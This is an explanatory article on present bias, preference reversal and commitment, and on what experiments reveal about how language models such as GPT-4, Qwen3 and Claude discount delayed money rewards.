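# Present bias and demand for commitment in language models' choices over time

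## What are present bias, preference reversal and commitment?

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, beyond ordinary impatience. Behavioural economists use it to explain why someone can resolve in December to start saving in January and then put it off again when January comes, even though their income and needs have not changed. They also use it to explain why people sometimes pay for arrangements that restrict their own later choices.

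Researchers now put the same questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They offer a model a smaller sum now or a larger one later, give it the chance to drop a plan, or ask whether it would accept a limit on its later options. The answers are easy to misread because several causes can produce the same choice.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the basic task as a forced choice between a smaller reward that comes sooner ("smaller-sooner") and a larger one that comes later ("larger-later"). Economists call this intertemporal choice and psychologists call it delay discounting, according to *Time Preference* (Cheung, 2024), a survey of how experimenters measure it. Most people and most animals would rather have a given reward earlier than later, so they value it less the longer it is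 delayed. This loss of value is called discounting, or more generally impatience. To measure it, an experimenter typically holds the smaller-sooner amount fixed and raises the larger-later amount step by step until the person switches to the later reward. The switching point gives the discount rate.

### Three discounting models

The traditional model in economics, which goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1937, is exponential:

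value = amount × δ^delay

Here δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1, and each period of delay reduces the value by the same proportion. If δ is 0.9 per month, $100 is worth $90 today if it arrives in one month and $81 if it arrives in two.

Psychologists mostly prefer a hyperbolic curve:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

A higher k means more impatience. Each further month of waiting removes a smaller proportion of the remaining value. With k at 0.22 a month, the first month removes 18 per cent of the value, the second removes 15 per cent of what is left, and the twelfth removes only 6 per cent of what is left by then. The curve came from experiments on animals. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) gives its general form as (1 + αt)^(−γ/α), where t is the delay, which reduces to the simple version when α and γ both equal k.

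Laibson himself used the beta-delta model, which is easier to handle. Phelps and Pollak had devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next. Its weights on successive periods are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. As the online textbook chapter *Present bias* explains, β (beta), also a number between 0 and 1, multiplies every future payoff once because the payoff is not immediate, and δ then applies for each period of delay as before. The model is exponential if β equals 1 and present-biased if β is lower.

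### A plan that does not survive the month

An agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 has present bias but no ordinary impatience. Suppose it can have $100 in month 1 or $120 in month 2 and, for simplicity, that each extra dollar is worth as much to it as the last.

Today, both payments are in the future, so β discounts both. The $100 is worth 70 and the $120 is worth 84, and the agent plans to wait for the $120. When month 1 arrives, the $100 is immediate, so β no longer applies to it and it is worth 100. The $120 is still a month away and still worth 84, so the agent takes the $100.

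The table sets this agent beside three others who face the same two payments.

| Agent | Today: $100 in month 1 | Today: $120 in month 2 | In month 1: $100 at once | In month 1: $120 a month later | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-delta, β = 0.7, δ = 1 | 70 | 84 | 100 | 84 | plans to wait, then takes $100 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.7 | 70 | 58.8 | 100 | 84 | takes $100, as planned |
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 90 | 97.2 | 100 | 108 | waits, as planned |
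| Hyperbolic, k = 0.22 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 100 | 98.4 | plans to wait, then takes $100 |

An exponential discounter never switches, whatever its δ. Today it compares 100δ with 120δ². Dividing both by δ gives 100 and 120δ, the same comparison it will face in month 1. At both times, it chooses to wait if δ is above five sixths and to take the $100 if δ is below.

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that a person will keep to their earlier plans at every date only if they discount the whole future at one constant rate. For example, suppose a person decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. They will keep to that plan in 1957 only if they still give the two years the same relative weight as they did in 1956. Strotz saw no reason why people should follow such a special discounting rule.

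The hyperbolic agent in the table also breaks its plan, but it switches about two weeks before the first payment is due, whereas the beta-delta agent switches only when the money is available. A hyperbolic agent does not always switch on this pair of payments. With k below 0.2 it chooses to wait on both occasions, and with k above 0.25 it prefers the $100 from the start.

### Why impatience is a different thing

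In the first two rows of the table, the present-biased (beta-delta) agent and the impatient exponential agent both take the $100 in month 1, because each values the delayed $120 at 84. An experimenter who asked only that question would learn only that both agents dislike waiting. When both dates are in the future, the exponential agent still wants the $100, but the present-biased agent prefers the $120.

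Cheung argues that a study of self-control must be able to detect inconsistent preferences, because differences in patience predict who makes short-sighted choices in general but not who will give in to temptation or break a resolution. To detect present bias, a study must vary whether the smaller, sooner reward is available immediately. Psychologists have usually kept it immediate and varied the wait for the larger one. A k fitted to such data measures how steeply someone discounts. The fitted formula implies that preferences can reverse, but this follows from the experimenter's choice of curve and not from any observed reversal.

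Consistent choices over one pair of payments don't rule out present bias either. An agent with β = 0.9 would value the two payments at 90 and 108 today, and at 100 and 108 in month 1. It would choose the later payment both times, because its present bias is too weak to outweigh the 20 per cent premium for waiting.

### Static reversal and plan revision

There are two ways to look for a reversal, and they do not measure the same thing.

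The easier way to test for preference reversal is to ask about two pairs of payments on the same day. The near pair is $100 today or $120 in a month, and the distant pair is $100 in a month or $120 in two months. Someone who takes the $100 in the near pair and the $120 in the distant pair shows a static reversal. The agent with β = 0.7 does this because it values the near payments at 100 and 84, and the distant ones at 70 and 84. The other way is to ask about the distant pair, wait a month, and ask about the same payments again. A person who first chose the $120 and now takes the $100, having learnt nothing new, has revised a plan.

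Researchers often use a static reversal to predict that a person will revise their plan. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) showed that this prediction also requires assuming time invariance, which he distinguished from stationarity and time consistency. Preferences are stationary if, on a given day, delaying two payments by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. They are time-invariant if the person applies the same rule on every date, measuring delays from that date. They are time-consistent if the ranking of two dated payments doesn't change as the days pass. Any two of these properties imply the third. A static reversal violates stationarity, so it implies a change of plan only if the person's preferences are also time-invariant. For example, someone whose rent is due this week may prefer $100 today to a later $120, but plan to wait for the $120 if offered the same choice next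 month, and still prefer to wait when next month comes. This person shows a static reversal but is time-consistent.

Halevy tested how often this happens with economics students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between a sooner payment of $10 or $100 and a slightly different amount one week later. The sooner payment was either immediate or four weeks away. Four weeks later they chose again. More than half were time-consistent, but a quarter of those had treated the near and distant pairs differently at the outset. About half of the students who were inconsistent over time had treated the two pairs the same at the outset, so the static test missed them.

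In a field experiment in Malawi, Giné, Goldberg and colleagues (2016, *Revising Commitments*) had farming couples divide roughly a month's wages between payments 61 and 91 days away. They then visited some households unexpectedly, 2 to 16 days before the first payment, and let them change the division. Revisions were common and went in both directions. People whose original answers had looked present-biased moved more money to the earlier date, as did people visited within six days of the payment. But the link with the original answers was concentrated among those who expected no change in how badly they would need the money, which suggests that foreseeable needs explain some of the other static reversals. Giné and colleagues also list inattention, confusion about the trade-off and a wish to please the experimenter as possible causes, none of which requires a conflict between a present and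 a future self.

### Who wants commitment

A present-biased agent may or may not foresee how its preferences will change. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) call an agent naive if it believes its future preferences will match its present ones, and sophisticated if it knows exactly how they will differ. Both kinds have the same β and the same momentary preferences, and differ only in what they expect their future preferences to be.

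A naive agent sees no use in restricting its later choices because it believes it will carry out its plan anyway. A sophisticated agent expects to abandon the plan, so it can use a restriction to get the outcome it now prefers.

In the $100 and $120 example, suppose a bank offers today to lock in the later payment. The sophisticated agent compares 84, the present value of the $120, with 70, the present value of the $100 that it knows it will otherwise take. It accepts the offer, and would even give something up for the lock. The naive agent expects to wait for the $120 anyway, so it sees no need for the lock.

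Without the lock, foresight can do harm. If the agents can also take $75 today, the naive agent compares 75 with 84, waits, and ends up with $100 in month 1. The sophisticated agent knows that the $120 is out of reach, so it compares 75 with 70 and takes the $75. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that, in general, sophisticated agents act sooner than naive ones when the reward is immediate, and that even a small present bias can then leave the sophisticated ones much worse off. The companion textbook chapter *Commitment* works through the same problem with a choice of three films, where the agent avoids it by buying a non-refundable ticket to the best one.

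Strotz had described both responses in 1956. A person who foresees the conflict can "precommit" by removing options or arranging a penalty, as Odysseus did when he had his crew bind him, or can settle for the best plan that he will actually follow. Strotz also explained that precommitment is not more common because the future is uncertain, and people will pay to keep their options open as well as to close them. So an agent that turns down a restriction may be naive, may have no present bias, or may value flexibility. Accepting a restriction is more informative, at least within the theory, because an agent with consistent preferences and no one else to guard against gains nothing by limiting its own choices.

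### What a language model is

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage, and repeats the process. Developers train the model on an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit that text. The text typically includes advice columns on saving, stories about people who cannot save, and academic papers on present bias. Developers then train the model further to behave as an assistant, using examples of good answers and rewards for the answers they prefer.

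The text a model receives is called the prompt. In ordinary use, the model's internal numbers no longer change, and its only memory is the current conversation. Nothing carries over to a new conversation unless a person or software puts it back into the prompt.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) argue in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the rule by which a model picks its next word has the same mathematical form as the random utility model, a standard economic account of how people choose among a few options. On that reading, a preference is a tendency to give some options higher probability than others, and a model can have one without wanting anything. The paper studied risk rather than time and found all twelve models to be risk-averse, but the preferences it measured failed tests of invariance when the prompts varied.

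The lack of memory matters most for plan revision. Halevy hid his students' first answers when they chose again, so that they would not repeat them just to look consistent, but the students could still remember what they had chosen. A model that gets the second question in a fresh conversation has no plan to revise. Pasting the earlier answer into the prompt gives the model a plan, but also a cue to stick to it.

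### In whose voice the model chooses

A prompt can ask a model to choose as itself, as an assigned persona, or as an adviser choosing for a user. A model given a persona, such as a retired teacher with debts, serves as a simulated human subject, which the economist John Horton calls *homo silicus*.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, used more than one of these voices. They report that models that reasoned correctly about time leaned towards the future when answering as AI decision makers, and adapted only partially when the researchers varied identity and place. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, put their money questions in the adviser's voice. A user is offered one sum now or another after a delay, and asks, "What should I choose?"

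A model can choose differently between the same two sums when it advises someone, plays a character or answers for itself, without being inconsistent. It may give a stranger sound advice to wait for the $120, and realistically portray a man behind on his rent as taking the $100. Neither answer shows what the model would choose for itself, and it is far from clear what value $100 would have to a program that has nothing to buy.

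### Imagined money and imagined time

In most of these tasks nobody pays any money and no time passes. A delay such as "in one month" is only a phrase in the prompt, so an experimenter who wants to imitate a plan revision has to write that the month is over. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a typical static test that uses hypothetical rewards. The model rates a smaller immediate reward against a larger later one on a seven-point scale, then does the same for a pair set far in the future. A shift from the smaller reward to the larger counts as hyperbolic discounting.

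Hypothetical rewards seem to work tolerably well in studies of people. Cheung cites one meta-analysis that found no effect of hypothetical payment on estimates of impatience and another that found none for present bias, although he still advises economists to pay real money where they can. Real payment can also make people look present-biased when they prefer cash today only because it is more certain and easier to collect than a later payment. But people can draw on their experience of waiting for money when they answer hypothetical questions, while a language model has only read about it. The human evidence therefore gives no assurance that a model's hypothetical answers would match what it did if a month really passed and the choice had consequences.

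## How steeply do language models discount delayed money?

Most tests of language models' choices over time measure impatience, and their results seem to conflict. Two studies of models from 2023 and early 2024 found them less patient than people, while a 2026 study found newer models several times more patient. The conflict comes partly from differences in the units and human comparison groups that the researchers used.

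### From 27 choices to one number

The psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues wrote a questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum after a stated number of days. One item offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days, and another offers $11 today or $30 in 7 days.

Each item has an indifference rate, the value of k at which the two sums are worth the same. Setting the sooner sum equal to later / (1 + k × days) and solving for k gives:

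k = (later / sooner − 1) / days

The first item's rate is (55/54 − 1)/117, or about 0.00016, and the second's is (30/11 − 1)/7, or about 0.25. A person will wait if their own k is below an item's rate and take the money today if it is above. Only an extremely patient person will wait 117 days for one more dollar, but anyone who isn't extremely impatient will wait a week for another $19.

If the items are in order of their indifference rates, a perfectly consistent person takes today's money up to some point in the list and waits on every item after it. That person's k lies between the rates of the two items on either side of the switch. People's answers don't always follow this pattern, so the scoring tries a series of candidate values, each between the rates of two neighbouring items, and counts how many of the 27 answers each value would predict. The person's k is the candidate that predicts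 the most answers, and the share it predicts measures consistency. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* gives Kirby's figure for people who did not use drugs as about 0.013, with 96 per cent consistency.

The reciprocal of k is the number of days of delay that halves a reward's value, because the formula divides the amount by 2 when k × days equals 1. Halving takes 77 days at a k of 0.013 and 625 days at 0.0016. For the two items above, it takes about 17 years at 0.00016 and 4 days at 0.25. Because the hyperbolic curve flattens with delay, a reward 154 days away is still worth a third of its full amount at a k of 0.013.

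### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, asked whether market researchers could use language models in place of survey respondents. They tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, prompting the models to assume they were survey participants paid in tokens. The models sometimes replied that an AI has no preferences, so before each question the researchers added a reply to the conversation history in which the model appeared to have agreed to take part.

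The smaller-sooner option was always 1,000 tokens in one month. Goli and Singh avoided immediate rewards to keep present bias out of the measurement. The larger-later option came between 1 and 36 months after the first and grew at an annual interest rate of between 5 and 200 per cent, so it ranged from 1,004 tokens after one extra month to 27,000 after three extra years. Nine delays and seven interest rates made 63 questions, which the researchers asked in 22 languages, 100 times each for GPT-3.5 and 10 times each for GPT-4. They swapped the order of the options half the time because both models tended to choose whichever was listed first.

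GPT-3.5 chose the larger, later reward 22 per cent of the time and GPT-4 only 16 per cent. GPT-3.5's share was almost the same at an interest rate of 5 per cent as at 200 per cent. GPT-3.5 did respond to the amounts when both rewards arrived at the same time, so Goli and Singh concluded that it compared rewards by time first and used the amount only to break ties. No discount rate describes this pattern, because even a very impatient discounter will wait if the later reward is large enough.

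GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, so Goli and Singh could estimate how steeply it discounted. They valued each reward exponentially, as amount / (1 + r)^years, where r is an annual discount rate, and assumed that the model chose the sooner option with this probability:

P(sooner) = V_sooner^(1/μ) / (V_sooner^(1/μ) + V_later^(1/μ))

V is the value of each reward and μ measures noise. When μ is close to zero, the model almost always chooses the more valuable option, and when μ is very large, it chooses at random. Fitting r and μ together distinguishes a steady preference for earlier rewards from random variation in the model's choices.

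In English, with dollars instead of tokens, the discount rate r was 119 per cent a year, which makes $100 due in a year worth about $46 today. Goli and Singh compared this with experiments on people, also in dollars, that had found rates between 4 and 30 per cent. In Danish, with kroner, GPT-4's rate was 129 per cent, compared with 25 to 28 per cent for Danes.

The language of the prompt also made a difference. German and Mandarin let speakers describe tomorrow in the present tense, whereas English usually requires "will" or "going to", and some economists have reported that speakers of languages like German save more. GPT-4 was also more patient in these languages. With tokens as the reward, its discount rate was between 172 and 195 per cent in the languages with weak future marking and between 195 and 221 per cent in the others. Individual languages differed far more than the two groups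 did. GPT-4 took the later reward 29 per cent of the time in Malay and 5 per cent of the time in Russian, and the order of the languages changed with the model and the style of prompt. GPT had also translated the prompts, which may have affected the answers. With so many other influences, the small average difference between the groups is hard to attribute to grammar.

GPT-4 was more patient when asked to think step by step before choosing. It chose the later reward 34.5 per cent of the time, and its discount rate fell to between 121 and 147 per cent across the two groups of languages. Its choices also followed the interest rate more closely. Goli and Singh warn against comparing these figures directly with ordinary experiments on people, since people also choose differently when they have to give reasons. They suggest using GPT-4's written reasons to generate hypotheses instead. For example,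 GPT-4 wrote more about risk and uncertainty as the gap between the two rewards grew, and a researcher could test whether people do the same.

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) reached the same conclusion with a different task. It adapted a 1991 experiment on people, in which the choice was between $1,000 later and a smaller sum now. The delay ran from 1 month to 50 years and the immediate sum from $0 to $1,000. The prompt stated that there were two monetary options and that the model must choose one. It assigned no character and mentioned no user, so this study comes as close as any of these to asking a model to answer as itself.

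The researchers drew 100 answers to each of 217 combinations of immediate sum and delay. For each delay, they looked for the model's switching point, the immediate sum it accepted half the time, and they fitted one hyperbolic curve to each model's switching points. If a model accepted $400 today over $1,000 in five years half the time, the hyperbolic formula would give a k of 0.025 a month.

Six of the nine models tested failed a check of basic competence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 preferred $0 today to some positive sum in the future. The smallest Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, sometimes valued the $1,000 more highly at a longer delay than at a shorter one. The three models that passed, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, all discounted more steeply than the people in the 1991 experiment. Choosing nothing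 now over something later is the same defect that Goli and Singh found in GPT-3.5, and it shouldn't be interpreted as impatience.

### Sixteen models choosing for a user

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent test, covering 16 models released between 2024 and November 2025. They include OpenAI's GPT-5 and the two newest models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model is told that it is choosing for a user between $100 right now and a larger sum later, and is asked to explain its reasoning.

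The researchers used four delays and raised the later sum in small steps:

| Delay | Later sum | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $100.10 to $105 | 10 cents |
| 6 months | $100.50 to $115 | 50 cents |
| 1 year | $101 to $120 | $1 |
| 5 years | $111 to $250 | $1 |

Fish and colleagues asked each question 20 times, reversing the options in half of the trials, and calculated how often the model chose to wait for each later sum. A chooser with a fixed interest rate would switch from never waiting to always waiting at a certain sum, so a graph of its choices would be a single step. They compared each model's curve with the steps for different interest rates and reported the rate whose step fitted best. The area between the curve and that step shows how far the model strayed from any fixed rate, and they converted it into a reliability score, where 1 is a perfect fit.

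A second version of the test checked whether the models could do the sums. The prompt gave the annual interest rate the user wanted to apply and asked the model to choose accordingly. The 15 models that took this test chose correctly between 94 and 100 per cent of the time, so miscalculation probably doesn't explain their scores in the main test. Adding a name for the user had almost no effect. Across 36 names and six models, the choice of model accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variation in the interest rate.

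Overall discount rates ranged from 3.8 per cent a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table lists an early and a late model from each of three companies.

| Model | Overall | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
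| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

GPT-5 behaved much like an exponential discounter, with nearly the same discount rate at every delay and a reliability of 0.98. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate for one month, by contrast, was more than twice its rate for a year. Nine of the 16 models had their highest rate at one month, and Fish and colleagues suggest that this may be because of the trouble of collecting a later payment. In one of 20 trials, Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down $105 in a month and explained that, for most users, the extra $5 was not worth the effort of waiting and keeping track of the money. A fixed amount of effort raises the annual rate most at short delays. If avoiding that effort is worth $1, it adds about 12 percentage points to the annual rate on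 $100 over one month, but only 0.2 points over five years.

Hyperbolic discounting would also produce rates that fall with delay, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge. Their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations or isolate present bias, because the $100 was always available immediately.

### The Kirby questionnaire and a search for switching points

The claim that newer models are more patient than people comes from *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. The researchers gave Kirby's 27 items to one Gemini model, one Claude model, and two small Alibaba models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The prompt told the Qwen models that they were a 35-year-old adult with a stable job and average finances. The paper calls this the default condition, but it gives the Qwen models a mild persona. The researchers set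 the models to always give their most probable answer, "now" or "later", so each question needed to be asked only once.

| Respondent | k | Days to halve a reward | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 | 93% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 625 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 625 | 93% |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | 77 | 96% |

On these figures, the models are five to eight times more patient than people. The scoring can return only a limited set of values, one for each gap between neighbouring items, so the three models with identical scores may still have different preferences.

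The researchers also used a second method on the Qwen models. They kept each item's immediate sum and delay fixed and varied the later sum up to 20 times the immediate sum, repeatedly halving the range until they found the dollar amount at which the answer changed. They then calculated k from each switching point with the same formula as before.

The search found a switching point for Qwen3-4B on 26 of the 27 items, with a median k of 0.018. On the questionnaire, this model had appeared about five times more patient than people, but the search put its k slightly above the human figure.

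Both results can be true of the same model. A questionnaire item shows only whether a chooser's k is above or below one particular rate. A model that waits for the $30 instead of taking $11 today could have any k below 0.25 on that item, and the scoring may still assign it 0.0025 because that value fits the most answers overall. If the search found that the model would wait for $16 but no less, its k on the item would be 0.065. Qwen3-4B's switching points varied widely, with a mean of 0.076 and a maximum of 0.657, so no single k describes its choices well. The human figure of 0.013 comes from Kirby's participants, who took only the questionnaire. People might also look less consistent if they were tested with the search.

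The search found switching points for Qwen3-8B on only 8 items. The researchers treat a missing switching point as a sign of extreme preference for money today. That can't be right for every item, because the model's questionnaire k of 0.0016 means it had chosen to wait on most items at their original amounts. On some of those items, it may have chosen to wait whatever the later sum was.

Written reasoning had opposite effects on the two Qwen3 models. When Qwen3-4B had to reason before it answered, the number of items with a switching point fell from 26 to 10. It repeated a stock sentence about how useful it is to have money immediately, and took $31 today over $620 in a week. For Qwen3-8B the number rose from 8 to 12, and the researchers describe its reasoning as weighing the two options instead of choosing "now" by reflex. GPT-4 had also become more patient when it wrote out its reasons.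 Results from three models, two of them from the same family, are not enough to show whether reasoning makes models in general more or less patient.

### Why did the comparison with people change direction?

One reason is that the studies compared the models with very different groups of people. This is clear when every estimate is converted to the amount each chooser would need in 117 days to give up $54 today.

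| Chooser | Estimate | Amount needed in 117 days |
|---|---|---|
| People in the dollar experiments that Goli and Singh cite | 4–30% a year | $55–59 |
| GPT-4 in 2023, in English with dollars | 119% a year | $69 |
| People who did not use drugs, Kirby questionnaire | k = 0.013 | $136 |
| Qwen3-4B, Kirby questionnaire | k = 0.0025 | $70 |
| Qwen3-8B, Kirby questionnaire | k = 0.0016 | $64 |
| The 16 models that Fish and colleagues tested | 3.8–11.4% a year | $55–56 |

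GPT-4 and Qwen3-4B would require almost the same amount. GPT-4 counts as impatient because its human counterparts would settle for $59 or less, while Qwen3-4B counts as patient because its counterparts wanted $136. The conversion is rough because it assumes that an annual rate holds over 117 days, and measured rates tend to vary with the length of the delay, in people and in some of these models. Even so, the gap between the two human groups is larger than any gap between the models, and large enough to change whether a model counts as patient or impatient.

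This doesn't account for the result from Ross and colleagues, who compared models and people on the same sums and delays. It also doesn't explain why the 2023 version of GPT-4 needed $69 when the 16 later models, even the oldest, needed only $55 or $56. Several differences between the studies could explain that gap.

The limits of the scales are the easiest explanation to rule out. In *EconEvals*, the offers for one year and five years stop at about 20 per cent a year. A model with GPT-4's rate of 119 per cent would have refused every offer, so the test could have shown only that its rate was above about 20 per cent. But the 16 models accepted offers well below that limit, and none had a one-year rate above 12 per cent. Kirby's questionnaire has the opposite limit, because the lowest return it offers for waiting is about 6 per cent a year. A model with GPT-5's rate would wait on all 27 items,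 giving the same answers as one that didn't discount at all.

The length of the delay also seems unlikely to explain the difference between a rate of 119 per cent and one of around 6 per cent. Ross and colleagues used delays of up to 50 years, but Goli and Singh used gaps of 1, 6 and 12 months, which also appear in *EconEvals*. The difference is too large to attribute to the longer delays alone. Written reasoning explains a little more, since *EconEvals* always asked for it, but GPT-4's rate with tokens stayed above 100 per cent even when the model reasoned step by step.

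The effect of familiarity is harder to judge, because psychologists have written a lot about the Kirby items and these may be in models' training data. Ross and colleagues reworded the experiments they borrowed but still could not rule out that models were recalling the originals. However, simply recalling human answers would push a model's k towards 0.013, and the models scored far below that. The 16 models in *EconEvals* were also patient when offered sums such as $103.70 in a month, which are unlikely to appear in any published questionnaire. So familiarity isn't needed to explain the models' patience, although it could still affect their Kirby scores.

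The remaining possible explanations are the model's generation and the voice in which it chooses. Generation clearly matters for the weakest models, since GPT-3.5 ignored the size of the reward and later models don't. Among more capable models the trend is mixed. In *EconEvals*, which keeps the prompt the same, Anthropic's models became more patient between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, while Google's newest model was less patient than its predecessors. These changes amount to a few percentage points, far less than the fall from 119 per cent to GPT-4o's 6.7 per cent, which coincides with a change of prompt.

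Goli and Singh's prompts made the model a survey participant paid in tokens, while those in *EconEvals* had models choose for a user. An adviser would ask what the user could earn by saving the $100, which leads to a single-digit interest rate whatever the adviser's own attitude to waiting. Ross and colleagues found some evidence that the assigned role matters within a single model. GPT-4's choices about risky gambles shifted one way when it played a teenager or a senior citizen and another way when it advised them. They did not test this with delayed money.

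None of the four studies gave an old and a new model the same questions in both voices, so their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Running the 2023 version of GPT-4 on the *EconEvals* prompt and GPT-5 on Goli and Singh's prompt would distinguish between them.

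## Do their choices reverse when both dates move further away?

Some language models' choices do reverse. In one test of four models from 2023 and 2024, three almost always chose the smaller, sooner sum when it was immediate but the larger, later sum when both were further off. Most of the evidence on models' choices over time cannot show such a reversal, because it comes from tests in which the sooner reward is always due today.

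### What a reward today leaves open

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the multiple at which a model was equally likely to choose either sum. The reciprocal of that multiple is the share of its value that a reward keeps after the delay. For example, a model that is indifferent between $1,000 now and $4,000 in a year values a dollar due in a year at 25 cents.

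The researchers then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to each model's values. For GPT-4o, the hyperbolic curve fitted closely and the exponential one poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale while the exponential fit got worse. This trend covers only models whose answers produced a consistent curve, because the main analysis left out the others.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the curve alone doesn't show this. A hyperbolic curve flattens at long delays, but if k is high, the reward has lost most of its value by then. With k at 0.25 a month, a reward five years away keeps only a sixteenth of its value.

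The experiment could not have shown any reversals, because the $1,000 was always available now. It also could not show whether a chooser discounts by the later reward's delay from today or by the gap between the two rewards, because these are the same length when the sooner reward is due today.

Suppose two choosers both use the hyperbolic formula with k at 0.25 a month, but one applies it to each reward's delay from today and the other applies it only to the time between the two rewards. Both would want $16,000 in five years in exchange for $1,000 today. They would also answer every other question in the experiment identically, because they differ only when the sooner reward is in the future.

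| Chooser | $100 today or $120 in 1 month | $100 in 12 months or $120 in 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts by distance from today | 100 against 96: takes the $100 | 25 against 28.2: waits for the $120 |
| Discounts by the gap between rewards | 100 against 96: takes the $100 | 100 against 96: takes the $100 |

The second chooser never reverses its choice. Economists call its pattern subadditive discounting, which means that it discounts a reward less over one long wait than over the same wait split into parts. It discounts a reward by 75 per cent over a single one-year gap, but by a total of 93 per cent over twelve consecutive one-month gaps.

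A beta-delta chooser could produce a similar curve, which an exponential would also fit badly, and Mazeika and colleagues did not fit the beta-delta model. Mistakes can also bend the curve. Enke, Graeber and Oprea suggest that complex comparisons would lead even people with exponential preferences to make hyperbolic choices. The GPT-4o results are therefore evidence against error-free exponential discounting, but not evidence for present bias in particular.

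### Delaying both rewards equally

The remedy is to repeat each choice with both dates moved later by the same amount, so that only their distance from today changes. A chooser whose discounting depends only on the time between the two dates then gives the same answer both times, as an exponential discounter does.

A single pair of amounts can miss a reversal. For example, a beta-delta chooser might give up $100 today only for at least $150 in a month, but give up $100 in a year for at least $105 a month after that. An experimenter who offers $120 as the later sum will see a reversal, while one who offers $160 will see the chooser wait both times. The experimenter learns more by raising the later sum until the answer changes, once for the near pair and once for the distant pair. If each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, dividing the distant switching amount by the near one gives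 β, which in this example is 105/150, or 0.7.

Random answers can also look like reversals. A model that chose by coin toss would take the smaller sum in the near pair and the larger sum in the distant pair a quarter of the time, and do the opposite another quarter of the time. Researchers therefore need to compare how often reversals occur in each direction.

Even a clear excess of reversals in one direction could have causes other than present bias. Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down $105 in a month partly because of the effort of keeping track of a later payment. That effort applies to only one option when the other is available today, but to both when both are in the future. Avoiding it could therefore produce a reversal without any present bias.

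### Halevy's conditions and a model without memory

Halevy's three conditions can be stated as comparisons between three questions:

1. On 1 January, do you want $100 today or $120 on 1 February?
2. On 1 January, do you want $100 on 1 February or $120 on 1 March?
3. On 1 February, do you want $100 today or $120 on 1 March?

Stationarity requires the same choice in questions 1 and 2, time consistency requires it in questions 2 and 3, and time invariance requires it in questions 1 and 3.

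This is why any two conditions imply the third. If answer 1 matches answer 2, and answer 2 matches answer 3, then answer 1 must match answer 3, and the same holds for any other pair of matches. With only two possible choices, at least two of the three answers always agree. If the remaining answer differs, exactly one condition holds.

| Answer that differs | Only condition that holds | Who might answer this way |
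|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Time consistency | A person whose rent is due in early January |
| Question 2 | Time invariance | The beta-delta agent with β = 0.7 |
| Question 3 | Stationarity | A person whose needs change unexpectedly during January |

Extra weight on the present doesn't have to produce the pattern in the second row. The economists Ericson and Laibson use "present-focused preferences" for a large class of models in which people prioritize what they experience now. They treat present bias as a special case and note that present-focused preferences need not be inconsistent over time or create a wish for commitment.

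Of the three conditions, time invariance holds automatically for a language model without memory. If a researcher asks question 3 in a fresh conversation and describes the payments as "$100 today or $120 in a month", the prompt is identical to question 1, so the model has the same probability of choosing each option even if a month has passed. The patterns in the first and third rows can therefore arise only by chance.

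A static reversal is therefore more informative about such a model than about a person. If the model takes the $100 in the near pair and the $120 in the distant pair, it will contradict its second answer when the date arrives and someone asks again in a fresh conversation. A researcher can predict this without waiting a month. The prediction no longer holds if the developer changes the model in the meantime, or if the prompt includes the calendar date, which would make the two prompts different.

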